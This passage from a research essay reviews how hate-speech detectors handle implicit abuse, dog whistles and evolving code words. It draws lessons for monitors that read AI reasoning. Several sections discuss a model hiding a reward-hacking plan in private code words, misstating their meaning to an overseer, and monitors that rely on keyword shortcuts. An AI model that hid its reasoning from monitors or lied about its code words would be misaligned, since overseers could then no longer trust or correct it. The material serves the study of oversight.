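The form of a post also helps predict whether it is abusive. Many SBIC posts are Reddit jokes with a question and a short answer, and more than 80% of the posts with this pattern are abusive. Jokes also make up about 40% of the implicit abuse that Wiegand and colleagues sampled from SBIC. A classifier could therefore do well by recognizing the format of Reddit jokes. It could also use a post's source, since SBIC mixes tweets, of which 14% are abusive, with posts from a white-supremacist forum, most of which presumably are.

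Obvious fixes do not work well. A classifier can still infer deleted group names from words like "Hitler" or "ISIS", and merging datasets makes the problem worse by adding differences in style between sources. Wiegand and colleagues recommend smaller datasets, each devoted to one type of implicit abuse, with harmless examples that match the abusive ones in topic, wording and source.

The researchers checked 50 tweets containing the clause "homosexuality is unnatural" and found that 76% reported the claim while clearly opposing it, which shows how much such examples matter.

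This criticism applies less to Latent Hatred. Its hateful and harmless tweets come from the same accounts and passed through the same filters, so source is a weaker clue to the label. But because the harmless tweets also come from hate groups, testing on them shows little about how a detector handles ordinary people's posts about immigration or religion, which make up most of what a platform has to moderate.

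### Scores on a different dataset

A classifier that has learned shortcuts should score lower on posts that someone else collected. Researchers usually measure this with macro-F1, the average of the F1 for hateful posts and the F1 for harmless ones. Macro-F1 tends to be higher than the F1 for hate alone. On Latent Hatred, for example, a BERT variant trained on tweets has an F1 of 69.6 for hate and 84.5 for harmless tweets, which gives a macro-F1 of 77.1. A macro-F1 of 77 is therefore no advance on the 2021 baseline, which had an F1 of 70.4 for hate.

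Muhamad and Sari (2026), in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, trained BERT on Latent Hatred and tested it on SBIC and on DynaHate, which people wrote to fool a classifier. Its macro-F1 dropped from 77.7 on Latent Hatred to 56.9 on SBIC and 53.3 on DynaHate, compared with about 50 for random guessing on either.

Newer models do much better. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several embedding models for hate speech. These models turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The largest, NV-Embed, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), transferred best to other datasets.

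| Macro-F1 | Latent Hatred | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on Latent Hatred (Muhamad and Sari) | 77.7 | 56.9 | 53.3 | – |
| Best earlier method, trained on Latent Hatred | 80.6 | 67.9 | 63.1 | 64.5 |
| NV-Embed, trained on Latent Hatred | 81.2 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 84.8 |
| NV-Embed, trained on the dataset it was tested on | 81.2 | 87.0 | 90.4 | 86.7 |

When trained and tested on Latent Hatred, the new models scored about the same as earlier ones. The best, another embedding model called Jasper, reached 81.7. The gains were large when models were trained on one dataset and tested on another. On ToxiGen, models trained on other datasets scored almost as well as those trained on ToxiGen itself. Most of the progress therefore does not show up in scores within a single dataset.

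The transfer is much weaker in the other direction. When trained on SBIC and tested on Latent Hatred, NV-Embed scored 66.4, almost the same as the best earlier method and about 15 points below its score after training on Latent Hatred. Reddit jokes may teach a model little about the propaganda of organised hate groups. The labels also differ, because SBIC counts a post as positive if annotators found it offensive, while Latent Hatred requires implicit hate. Some of the lost points therefore come from the difference in labels, and a detector could not recover those by getting better at recognising implied hate.

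The written implications modestly improve transfer. Muhamad and Sari trained BERT to give a tweet and its implied statement similar representations, and to separate the tweet from harmless ones that resemble it. This model scored 61.4 on SBIC and 59.2 on DynaHate, compared with 59.2 and 54.8 for the same method without the implications. Switching to a bigger and better model raised the scores far more.

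Adding background knowledge barely improved detection. Cheremetiev and colleagues asked a language model to write a neutral note on the context of each tweet, then gave the BERT variant the note along with the tweet. Macro-F1 rose from 77.1 to 77.3.

The improved detectors still make mistakes because of a tweet's topic. NV-Embed tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people and miss hateful ones about the American alt-right. It rated "Jews are stupid" 69% likely to be hateful, but "White people are stupid" only 53% likely.

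### Telling a model what codes look like

A detector might do better if someone explained the tricks to it. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking the Code*, define six "codetypes", or ways of wrapping up a hateful message:

- irony, where the intended meaning conflicts with the surface one
- metaphor, such as comparing a group to animals
- pun, including words that merely sound like a banned one
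- argot, the private vocabulary of a community
- abbreviation, such as "WPWW" for "white pride world wide"
- idiom, meaning colloquial or dialect phrases

They started from 43 rhetorical devices and new-word patterns in Chinese, cut these to ten, and then kept the six most common in 200 Chinese posts. These six accounted for about 80% of cases in those posts.

Wei and colleagues gave three models of the Llama 2 generation codetype names, explanations, examples or some combination of these. In one set-up, the model answered directly whether a post was implicit hate. In the other, a simple classifier made that judgment from the model's internal representations. They report that codetypes improve detection, but the detailed scores are mixed.

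The best version of the second set-up raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama model's F1 on Latent Hatred from 62.8 to 70.3. Some versions made Baichuan2, another of the three models, perform much worse. On ISHate, another English dataset, its F1 fell from 55.1 to 14.4 when it received everything at once. When asked directly about Chinese posts, the 13-billion-parameter Llama model did worse with every version of the codetypes than with none. The second set-up had 21 versions for each model and dataset, so comparing the best one with a single baseline makes the benefit look larger and more dependable than it is.

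The extra information also led the models to wrongly flag neutral remarks about sensitive groups and innocent posts that used one of the devices. One such post contained "xswl", a Chinese abbreviation similar to "LOL". Irony, slang and abbreviations are common in harmless posts, but a model given a list of their hateful uses seems more likely to label them hateful.

### Results from current language models

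*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) ran HateCheck in September 2026 on four language models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Without special training, all four reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) between 95.3% and 96.6%. The crude failures of 2020 have mostly gone, although HateCheck has been public for years and the models may have been trained on it.

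Wang and Song then looked at 421 templates, each with versions that differ only in which of seven groups they name. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The models also gave a reason for each label. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 Preview missed the version about women, it described the sentence as personal dislike or as aimed at an individual, or denied that it targeted a group. For the same 22 templates, it described an otherwise identical sentence about another group as an attack on a protected group.

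Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap and created a new one. One model began to miss more of the hate directed at immigrants, whom the definition does not mention by name.

All four models were wrong on the same case 9.5 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Many of these cases are abuse of individuals, which the models count as hate and HateCheck does not, so part of the overlap comes from different definitions of hate. The overlap still makes a second model a weaker check on the first than you would expect from its accuracy.

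*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) compared how well models including GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 detect implicit hate speech, and found GPT-4 best on English datasets and DeepSeek-V3 best on Chinese ones. More capable models can still be biased towards certain topics. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that language models' false alarms for toxicity were associated with particular subjects, above all politics, and that the more advanced GPT-4 Turbo had stronger stereotypes.

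Recognising a coded term is also different from responding to it sensibly. In *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond, using a benchmark called DogBench. They wrote 50 templates, such as a request to join an online discussion of some term, and filled them with dog whistles from a published glossary to make 11,150 prompts. For comparison, they filled the same templates with openly offensive words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the answers from ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

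On average, 16.7% of the models' answers to dog whistles were harmful, compared with 3.8% of their answers to offensive words. Larger models were no safer. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the dog-whistle prompts, compared with 16.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may understand the coded meaning better and go along with it.

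The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the judge used different rules for the two sets. An answer to a dog whistle could count as harmful if it looked innocent but became hateful once one knew the term's second meaning, while an answer to an offensive word counted only if it was openly harmful. Most of the harmful answers to dog whistles looked innocent, so the looser rule could explain much of the gap. Under that rule, a model could fail by taking the term at face value and writing something cheerful about it. DogBench shows that safety training prompted by offensive words does not reliably cover coded ones, but it doesn't measure how often a model would spot a dog whistle if asked to look for one.

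### The lesson for tests of monitors

None of these experiments involved a monitor reading a model's reasoning, so what follows for monitors is inference.

A monitor's score on openly stated misbehaviour is probably a poor predictor of its score on indirect cases. Traces in which a model writes "Let's hack" are easy to collect and label, so they are likely to fill a test set. They resemble posts with slurs, which older hate speech detectors handled well. A useful test would report separate scores for plans stated openly, plans in vague or euphemistic wording, and harmful choices with an innocent-sounding reason.

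A monitor is likely to use alarming words as a shortcut, but these words also appear in innocent work. A programmer may exploit a symmetry to speed up a calculation, bypass a broken cache or kill a process, and a model doing honest security work will often write about attacks. Suppose that a test has 100 guilty traces, 90 of which contain "exploit" or "bypass", and 100 innocent traces from routine office tasks, 5 of which do. A monitor that only looked for those two words would have an AUROC of 0.925. Now suppose that it moves to a security team, where 60 of 100 innocent traces contain either word but only 20 of 100 guilty ones do, because the guilty models do not state their plans. The AUROC drops to 0.30, which is worse than guessing. These figures are invented, but Wiegand and colleagues found the same mechanism in SBIC. Kakkar and colleagues provide some direct support in their work on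 guard models, where they noted that reasoning traces often mention harmful topics for harmless reasons.

The source of the traces could mislead a monitor in the same way. If researchers get guilty traces by instructing one model to sabotage its task, and innocent traces from the normal use of another, a trained monitor can learn to tell the two models apart. A monitor that is only prompted has no such training set to learn from, but the topic biases in language models' toxicity judgments suggest that it would still have misleading associations.

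HateCheck's matched pairs would transfer well to monitoring model reasoning. For the model that has to fix a date function, two traces could both contain the words "handle the known inputs directly", with a specification that allows only five dates in one case and other dates as well in the other. A monitor that gives both traces the same score has not taken the specification into account. Swapping details that should make no difference, such as the programming language or the client's name, would reveal biases like the one Wang and Song found for women.

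Developers could also train or tune a monitor on some kinds of misbehaviour and some models, and test it on others. They could copy the written implications in Latent Hatred by adding a sentence to each trace that contains misbehaviour, describing what the model was doing. A monitor would then get full credit only if it identified the plan. A monitor that flags the fake date function because the word "return" looked suspicious has the right label but has not found the stored answers, and it would probably miss a fake repair that avoids the word.

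## Can a detector find code words it has not seen before?

Detectors can sometimes find code words they have not seen before, but not reliably. When researchers hid most of a list of known dog whistles and had programs search real posts for the missing terms, nearly all the suggestions were wrong. Detectors do much better when someone specifies which word to check.

Papers on coded language use "detection" for three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Explanation means giving the hidden meaning of a term that someone has already identified. Disambiguation means deciding whether a known term has its coded meaning in a particular sentence. For example, "soy" is an insult on some forums but refers to the bean elsewhere. Discovery means finding a coded term that nobody has listed yet.

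### Explaining a known code word

Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, compiled a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, mostly from US politics, with more than 1,000 variant forms. They took the terms from academic papers, news coverage, blogs and community wikis. Each entry gives the term's covert meaning, the sort of person who uses it and at least one real example.

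They then tested whether GPT-3 could explain the terms. They put 480 forms of the terms into 12 prompts, and one author read all 5,760 answers. When the prompt only asked what a term meant, 8.5% of the answers contained the covert meaning. When the prompt also defined dog whistles and asked what the term "secretly" meant, 54.3% did. At least one of the 12 prompts produced the covert meaning for about 80% of the dog whistles, so GPT-3 had usually learned something about the term. But a moderator who doesn't already know the meaning can't tell which of the 12 answers to believe.

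GPT-3 gave the covert meaning in 56.0% of its answers about terms from formal politics, such as "family values", and in 29.4% of its answers about internet slang. The gap was wider when the researchers asked it to list dog whistles from memory, with GPT-3 producing 69.4% of the glossary's formal terms and 12.9% of the informal ones. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised articles exposing particular dog whistles. If so, the test partly measures how much publicity a term has had, and a model's private code would not have had any publicity.

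GPT-4 did better on a handful of real examples but still made mistakes. One example contained "did you see Kyle?", which white supremacists use because "see Kyle" sounds like "Sieg Heil". GPT-4 correctly linked the message to white supremacy, but it missed the phrase and invented a different explanation.

Mendelsohn and colleagues also used the glossary to test whether code words get past a filter. They took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck and filled the gaps with ordinary group names, slurs or dog whistles, producing 7,665 sentences. Perspective API gave lower average toxicity scores to the versions with dog whistles than to the others, whether the dog whistles were racist, antisemitic or transphobic. It also scored the versions with slurs as less toxic on average than those with ordinary group names, which suggests that it often failed to detect that a word referred to a group.

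### Telling coded uses from ordinary ones

A glossary cannot show whether a given post uses a word in its coded sense. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) collected about 7 million Reddit comments and excerpts from US congressional speeches that contained a term from the glossary. They gave GPT-4 a term, its coded meaning and ten passages containing the term, and asked which passages used it as a dog whistle. They repeated each request several times and kept only the labels that stayed the same.

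Kruk and colleagues tested the method on 124 passages they had labelled by hand, and about 96% of those that GPT-4 marked as coded really were. The method discards any passage on which GPT-4 gives inconsistent answers, which raises precision but lowers recall. They then ran it on 100,000 randomly chosen passages, with three requests each, and obtained 16,550 coded examples covering 298 dog whistles.

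When they checked 400 of these by hand, precision was 85.3%. The first test was probably easier, because it covered only 13 terms and left out the few passages on which the two annotators disagreed.

Some apparent errors were coded meanings missing from the glossary. The glossary lists "terrorist" as a dog whistle against Muslims, but some Reddit users applied it to liberals who support LGBTQ+ rights. Counting such cases as correct raises precision to 89.4%. Most of the remaining errors came from people who referred to the coded meaning without endorsing it, such as a member of Congress warning that the campaign against terrorism could turn into a war on Islam. A monitor of model reasoning would face a similar problem when a model mentions a way to cheat but rejects it.

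In that experiment, GPT-4 had both the term and its coded meaning. In a harder test, Kruk and colleagues gave models 100 sentences, half of them containing a dog whistle, and did not say which word to examine. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 correctly judged whether a sentence contained a dog whistle 85.0% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 59.8% when it also had to identify the term and to 54.6% when it had to define it. With a few examples, Google's Gemini scored 86.7%, 75.5% and 73.5% on the same three tasks. Crowd workers scored 66.8%, 49.0% and 47.3%, even though they could choose terms and definitions from a list. A model can often detect that a sentence contains a dog whistle but still misidentify the term, typically because it picks a word that is provocative but not coded.

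### How discovery works

Most discovery methods start with a few known code words, called seed terms, and search for other words that appear in the same contexts. They rely on people keeping much the same wording around a code word when they replace it.

Suppose that members of the neighbourhood group in the bicycle example have long called the newcomers "tourists", which the moderators know, and have recently switched to "campers". A program can count how often certain words appear within five places of each term. These counts are invented:

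| | bike | gone | welcome | tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tourists | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| campers | 6 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| neighbours | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Each row is a list of numbers, or vector, and the usual measure of how alike two vectors are is their cosine similarity. The program multiplies the rows entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two vectors. For "tourists" and "campers" this gives

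(8×6 + 6×5 + 1×0 + 0×3) / (√101 × √70) ≈ 0.93

For "tourists" and "neighbours" it gives about 0.19, so "campers" goes to the top of the moderators' list.

Real systems use word embeddings, which are vectors that a program learns by predicting words from their neighbours. Word2Vec, a widely used method from 2013, learns one vector for each word. The program can take the ten words closest to each seed, the ten closest to each of those, and so on.

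Masked-word prediction uses the surrounding words more directly. The program blanks out a seed term in a sentence ("another bike gone, thanks to the ___") and has a language model propose replacements. It repeats this for many sentences and keeps the most likely proposals. These models fill a blank with a single token from a fixed vocabulary, so they cannot propose a phrase or most newly coined words. A variant avoids this limit by first collecting common phrases from the posts, then inserting each one into the blank and measuring how probable the resulting sentence is.

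All these methods need the new word to occur often. If "campers" had appeared only once, beside "bike", its row would be 1, 0, 0, 0 and its similarity to "tourists" would be 0.80, the same as for "helmet", "lock" or any other word seen only once, beside "bike".

### The FETCH! test

Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, measured how well discovery works. They gave each system a collection of posts and a fifth of the known dog whistles that occur in it, and scored it on how many of the others it found. They used three collections:

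- about 16,000 Reddit posts from the Silent Signals data, each containing a dog whistle
- about 300,000 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right
- 7 million tweets, of which 1 million contained a term from the Mendelsohn glossary

One in seven tweets in the Twitter collection contains a listed term, far more than a moderator would normally see, though Sasse and colleagues call the collection realistic.

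The score is F0.5, a relative of F1 that gives more weight to precision, because a person has to check every suggestion:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The table shows the best result for each method, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Reddit | Gab | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 5.91 | 1.86 | 2.47 |
| Masked-word prediction | 1.14 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Masked-phrase prediction | 2.03 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
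| EarShot, filter and keywords | 14.55 | 5.70 | 4.63 |
| EarShot, direct extraction | 23.29 | 3.52 | 1.17 |

The first three methods are older. Sasse and colleagues say they score below 5%, which is true of every result except Word2Vec's on Reddit, where every post contained a dog whistle.

EarShot, Sasse and colleagues' own system, turns whole posts, rather than single words, into vectors. For each post that contains a seed term, it finds the nearest neighbouring post. In the direct version, a language model reads these neighbouring posts and lists any dog whistles in them. In the version that uses less computation, a hate speech classifier or a language model discards posts that look harmless, and a keyword program picks out prominent words from the rest. Sasse and colleagues report an improvement of 2 to 20 points. On each collection, the best version of EarShot beats the best older method,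 by about 2 points on Twitter, 4 on Gab and 17 on Reddit.

The filtering and direct versions scored low on Twitter for different reasons. The best filtering version had a precision of 10% but found only 1.47% of the hidden terms, or about two. The best direct version found 60%, but more than 99% of its suggestions were wrong. A research team with plenty of time might still prefer the direct version, since a long, mostly useless list can contain terms that nobody else has noticed.

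EarShot struggles partly because its filter uses classifiers trained on hate speech, which keep the most overt posts. On Gab, it mainly returned explicit slurs, while plain Word2Vec found less obvious coinages such as "chosenites". No system found emoji codes like the "OK" hand sign. The systems also missed terms with common innocent uses, such as "Federal Reserve", and many recent terms, such as "jogger", which became a code word in 2020.

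The benchmark only approximates a test of discovery, because it counts a term as correct only if researchers already knew it. A system that found a new dog whistle would lose points. EarShot's language models, however, may have seen the glossary in training and recalled some of the terms they found. The models were also small open ones from 2023 and 2024, and current models would probably do better.

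### Slang with and without context

de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, studied a broader target, the in-group language of extremists, which includes harmless slang as well as coded hate. They collected 19.4 million posts from Incels, a misogynist forum, and Stormfront, a white supremacist one. An existing method ranked each forum's words by social and temporal patterns in how members used them. Experts on these groups then judged the top 3,050 words for each forum and accepted 1,401 for Incels and 399 for Stormfront.

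That is 46% and 13% of the suggestions, much better than in FETCH!, but the target was easier because a word only had to mark its user as a likely member of the group. The method also had years of posts to work with.

The researchers gave seven language models the same task as the experts, and the best model, Llama 3.3, reached an F1 of 80.0 on Incels and 64.4 on Stormfront. Many Incels terms reuse the same pieces, such as "-cel" and "-maxx", so even a new term is easy to recognise. Removing 570 terms that contain such pieces lowered the best Incels score to 71.0.

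Example posts helped most with definitions. Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7% of the Incels terms without any posts and 90.3% with ten posts containing the term. For Stormfront, one post improved the score a lot, but nine more added little, and the final score was 73.5%. De Kock and colleagues think this is because Stormfront relies more on acronyms and symbols. Someone who reads "KLASP" in ten posts may gather that it is a friendly greeting among Klansmen, but can't work out that it stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle". Context can also mislead, as with "apache", which the forum also uses in a transphobic joke, but which referred to actual helicopters in all ten example posts.

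### Describing the tricks instead of the words

A detector that knows the usual ways of making code words might not need a list of them. *Beyond Surface Forms* tested this idea on 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts, of which 44.8% contained a coded expression, often meant to get a sensitive topic past a filter. The researchers gave three current language models a description of 11 encoding mechanisms, such as respelling, sound-alikes, ciphers and emoji, along with four examples.

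GPT-5.4 correctly judged 84.3% of the posts when given this description and 78.5% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 1 point from the description and DeepSeek V4 gained 3. A program that used Word2Vec to measure each post's similarity to seed terms scored 51.5%, less than the 55.2% it would have got by always answering "no". Simple classifiers reached about 68% when no keyword appeared in both the training and the test posts.

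The description helped GPT-5.4 most with ciphers and other rule-based codes, raising its detection rate from 59% to 95% on the 63 posts that contained one. About 15% of the coded expressions combined several mechanisms, such as "161", which replaces the initials of "Anti-Fascist Action" (AFA) with their positions in the alphabet. A model that can recognize both letter-number codes and initials might decode "161" even if it has never seen it before.

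The same description, unchanged, helped all three models on 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 70.0%. The reviews come from *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), which tested earlier language models. Their results were also uneven, and no model had both the best precision and the best recall.

These results are much more encouraging than those from FETCH!, but they don't show that a model can spot a code it has not seen before, because the models had probably seen many of the English expressions in training. Even with the description, GPT-5.4 found only 62% of the coded expressions, and a larger share of the phrases it picked out were wrong than when it had no description.

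### A code that only one model uses

A list of suspicious phrases doesn't help a monitor detect phrases that aren't on it. The monitor can explain a listed phrase and, if it reads the context, judge whether the model intends the sinister meaning. The Silent Signals method could be applied to this judgment fairly directly. A developer could give the monitor ten passages containing "handle the known inputs directly", state the sinister meaning, and ask which passages fit it.

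Whether methods for finding new code words also work on model reasoning depends on where the model's code comes from. Training may give a model a vocabulary it uses in thousands of separate runs, such as the odd words Schoen described. According to a discussion of *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times more often in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model than in web text.

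A developer can find new code words without seed terms by dividing each word's frequency in the model's reasoning by its frequency in ordinary text. Some of the older code-word detectors that Sasse and colleagues review similarly train word embeddings on two collections of text and look for the words whose vectors differ most. A developer could compare a model's reasoning before and after a stage of training in the same way. Developers have an advantage over moderators here because they can generate as much text from the model as they like. But the comparison only finds unusual words, so it would also flag harmless jargon. It also doesn't show what the words mean, if they have a stable meaning.

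A code that a model makes up during a single run is much harder to detect. In "Q the five, then K" from the date-conversion example, Q stands for storing the answers. This code has no seed terms and no other users. If Q occurs only once, counting the words around it gives almost no information about it.

A language model given the whole trace might still work out what Q means. A long trace can use Q many times, rather like the ten posts in the IYKYK experiment, and the finished function would contain the five stored answers. But a single letter has no familiar parts, so Q is more like Stormfront's acronyms than "-maxx". None of these experiments used model reasoning, and much of the success with human codes may come from glossaries and news articles in the language models' training data.

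### Asking the model what it meant

Researchers who study dog whistles can rarely ask the people who use them what a term means. Mendelsohn and colleagues point out that in-group members have little incentive to explain a term, because doing so would defeat its purpose. But a developer can ask the model that wrote the text, as Karpov suggested for visible substitute symbols.

The best evidence that a detector can find unfamiliar code words comes from *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues added invented words to the vocabulary of Gemma 3, a small Google model with 4 billion parameters, and taught it their meanings using only examples. For one word, each training prompt asked an ordinary question and then used the word to request a kind of answer, and the sample answers were all wrong. Training changed only the new word's embedding.

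Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma to describe the answers this word produces. It replied that they had "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although no training text had described the word.

To check such descriptions, the researchers replaced the invented word in the prompt with its description and measured whether the model behaved the same way. They scored the result from 0%, the model's normal behaviour, to 100%, the behaviour in the training examples. Across seven words, the invented words averaged 92%, while the full descriptions, which a second model wrote by summarising Gemma's answers to 12 questions, averaged 83%. Single synonyms scored much lower, with the first one Gemma offered averaging 25%.

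The descriptions sometimes failed. One word made Gemma overuse "like", and putting the word's description in the prompt reproduced only 32% of the effect. Even that may not reflect insight into the word's meaning, because the summarising model could have based the description on how often Gemma wrote "like" in its answers.

In another case, Hewitt and colleagues trained Gemma to give one-sentence answers when it saw an invented word, and one of the synonyms Gemma gave for the word was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the invented word, also became much briefer when asked for one. Hewitt and colleagues call such terms machine-only synonyms. They are little use to a human overseer, who would probably not guess "keep it short" if told that a code word meant "lack".

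The experiment differs considerably from a monitor questioning a model about its reasoning. Gemma could read the invented words but not write them, the researchers knew what each word was meant to do, and the model had no reason to hide anything. Informal attempts on a real case have been less successful. When users asked GPT-5 what "marinade" meant in its reasoning, it sometimes said the word stood for a hard requirement, but at other times it gave unrelated meanings. The users asked in new conversations, so the model may have been guessing from the word's ordinary sense.

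A model that is trying to conceal a plan has the same reason to lie about its code words as the members of a hate group. It could claim that Q meant "query the specification". A developer could partly check this claim with the substitution test, by replacing Q in the reasoning with the claimed meaning and letting the model continue from there. If the model then writes a proper conversion function, the explanation was probably false. If it still stores the five answers, the developer has learned little, since other parts of the reasoning may have contained the plan.

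The person who asked might also be unable to understand an honest answer. Schulz raises the possibility that a model will reason with concepts alien to human thought, so that reading its reasoning would be like a layperson reading a proof in abstract mathematics. The overseer also needs a reason to ask, which "Q" provides but the loan model's routine-looking summaries did not.

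## How does coded vocabulary change when platforms police it?

When a platform blocks a coded term, people who still want to discuss the subject tend to respell the term or replace it. As the platform blocks more terms, its detection can seem to improve even though the behaviour continues under terms it hasn't blocked. The best-documented case began around April 2012, when Instagram blocked searches for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others.

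### The Instagram hashtag ban

Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, studied how the community that used those hashtags responded. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, reanalysed the data and described how the first team had collected it. Many banned tags no longer returned results, so the first team started with nine related tags that still worked and used the tags that appeared alongside them to find more. After removing posts about recovery, they had 6.5 million posts from January 2011 to November 2014. They then searched for similar spellings of 17 of the most popular tags that Instagram had banned or restricted, checked them by hand and found 672 variants, about 40 per tag.

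About 2.4 million of the posts contained an original tag or a variant, and 51% of these contained only variants. Stewart and colleagues measured each variant's edit distance from the original tag, which is the fewest characters someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one spelling into the other. "#anarexia" is one edit away from "#anorexia", and "#anarexyia" is two.

| Edits from the original tag | Number of variants | Share of posts with such a variant |
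|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 221 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 108 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 50 | 10.4% |

Variants became more common over time, especially those with three or four edits. The 50 variants with four edits appeared in about five times as many posts as the 221 variants with two, so a variant's success depended heavily on whether other people copied it.

Twitter did not restrict these tags, so it serves as a comparison. Of 4,043 sampled tweets with an original tag or a variant, 15.0% had a variant, compared with 51.9% of the Instagram posts. After the ban, the share of posts with variants rose by about 13 points on Instagram and did not change significantly on Twitter. This is fairly strong evidence that the ban caused much of the respelling. The size of the gap is less certain, because the researchers searched Twitter for variants they knew from Instagram and would have missed any used only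 on Twitter.

Posts with variants also received more engagement. Stewart and colleagues found that likes, but not comments, rose slightly with the number of edits, after accounting for differences in members' popularity.

According to *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016), Georgia Tech's summary of the original study, posts under the variants discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than the wider eating-disorder community did. This comparison can't establish the headline's further claim that banning words "makes it worse", because people who were more seriously ill may have been more determined to keep posting. Stewart and colleagues did find that members who stayed in the community for at least ten weeks were somewhat more likely to use variants than those who left sooner.

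### Variation, selection and copying

Coded vocabulary changes through a process that resembles natural selection. People produce several versions of a term, the platform's filter removes some, and others copy the ones that remain. Nobody has to plan the change or understand how the filter works.

Suppose 70 people in the neighbourhood group from the earlier examples each write one hostile post a week about the newcomers. Forty of them say "tourists", 20 say "campers" and 10 say "guests". At the end of each week, the moderators block the most common term. After the first block, 10 of the 40 people who said "tourists" switch to a newly coined word, and the other 30 switch to "campers" or "guests" in proportion to each term's popularity.

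| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tourists | 40 | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| campers | 20 | 40 | blocked | blocked |
| guests | 10 | 20 | 40 | blocked |
| pilgrims | – | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| ramblers | – | – | 10 | 20 |
| scouts | – | – | – | 10 |
| Hostile posts written | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Hostile posts the filter stops | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of week 1's posts it would stop | 0% | 57% | 86% | 100% |

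The last row shows the detection rate moderators would measure if they tested every new version of the filter on posts saved from week 1. That rate climbs to 100% in three weeks, while the filter stops none of the posts people are currently writing.

Counting removals can mislead in a similar way. As the list of blocked words grows, the filter will remove more posts by the few people who have not heard that a word is blocked, as well as more innocent posts.

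A better test would use only posts written after the filter's latest update. Someone would have to label those posts without relying on the filter's list, and so would still have to find code words that nobody has listed yet.

The Instagram data only partly fit this explanation. In the example, the same 70 people switch from word to word. On Instagram, individual members used fewer variants the longer they stayed, and many returned to standard spellings. The community as a whole still used more variants over time, because each wave of newcomers used more of them, and more heavily altered ones, than the members already there.

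Evasion alone doesn't easily explain why the spellings kept drifting. Changing one letter is enough to get past a ban on an exact spelling, so there is little reason to change four unless the platform has also banned the simpler variants. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have used extreme spellings to show that they belonged, or to claim a tag as their own. Some newcomers may also have been old members who were more careful after Instagram banned their earlier accounts. The researchers couldn't distinguish between these explanations because they couldn't see when people had joined Instagram.

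### Readers have to keep up

A word that changes too much becomes useless to the people it is meant for. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, tried to measure this trade-off. They altered each of 20 false statements about COVID-19 using seven methods, such as respelling, abbreviation and code words, each at five levels of intensity, to produce 700 texts. Seven language models then judged whether each text was misinformation and, in a separate test, tried to restore the original words.

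As the alterations increased, detection fell significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and method, and success at restoring the words fell significantly in 33. Respelled words mostly remained readable but were still detectable.

Fewer code words were needed to stop a model from restoring the original words than to stop it from detecting misinformation. Fillies and colleagues estimated that, depending on the model, it took 1.7 to 3.7 code words in a sentence before the model missed half of the misinformation, but only 0.5 to 1.2 before the same model failed to restore the words half of the time. A detector can often judge a sentence from its unchanged words, without working out what the code word stands for.

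A new code word is therefore a bad choice for a writer whose readers don't know it. Fillies and colleagues argue that readers who share more background can follow more heavily altered text, so a close community can move further from ordinary language than a public account can. Their experiment did not test this, because it had no human readers and measured recovery of the exact word, which is harder than getting the gist.

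### Respelling without a filter to evade

"Algospeak" is a popular name for wording that people change to get past automated moderation while keeping it understandable to their audience, such as "unalive" for "kill" or "die". It is common on TikTok, and much of it has nothing to do with hostility. Yates (2024), in *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, interviewed the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun, who calls it "linguistic self-censorship" and studies how people avoid algorithms that may wrongly classify their posts as offensive.

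People also alter words for reasons other than evading filters. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) notes that some users want only certain people to understand them, which is closer to a dog whistle. An altered spelling may suggest that the writer expects a filter, but it is weak evidence of whether the post is harmful.

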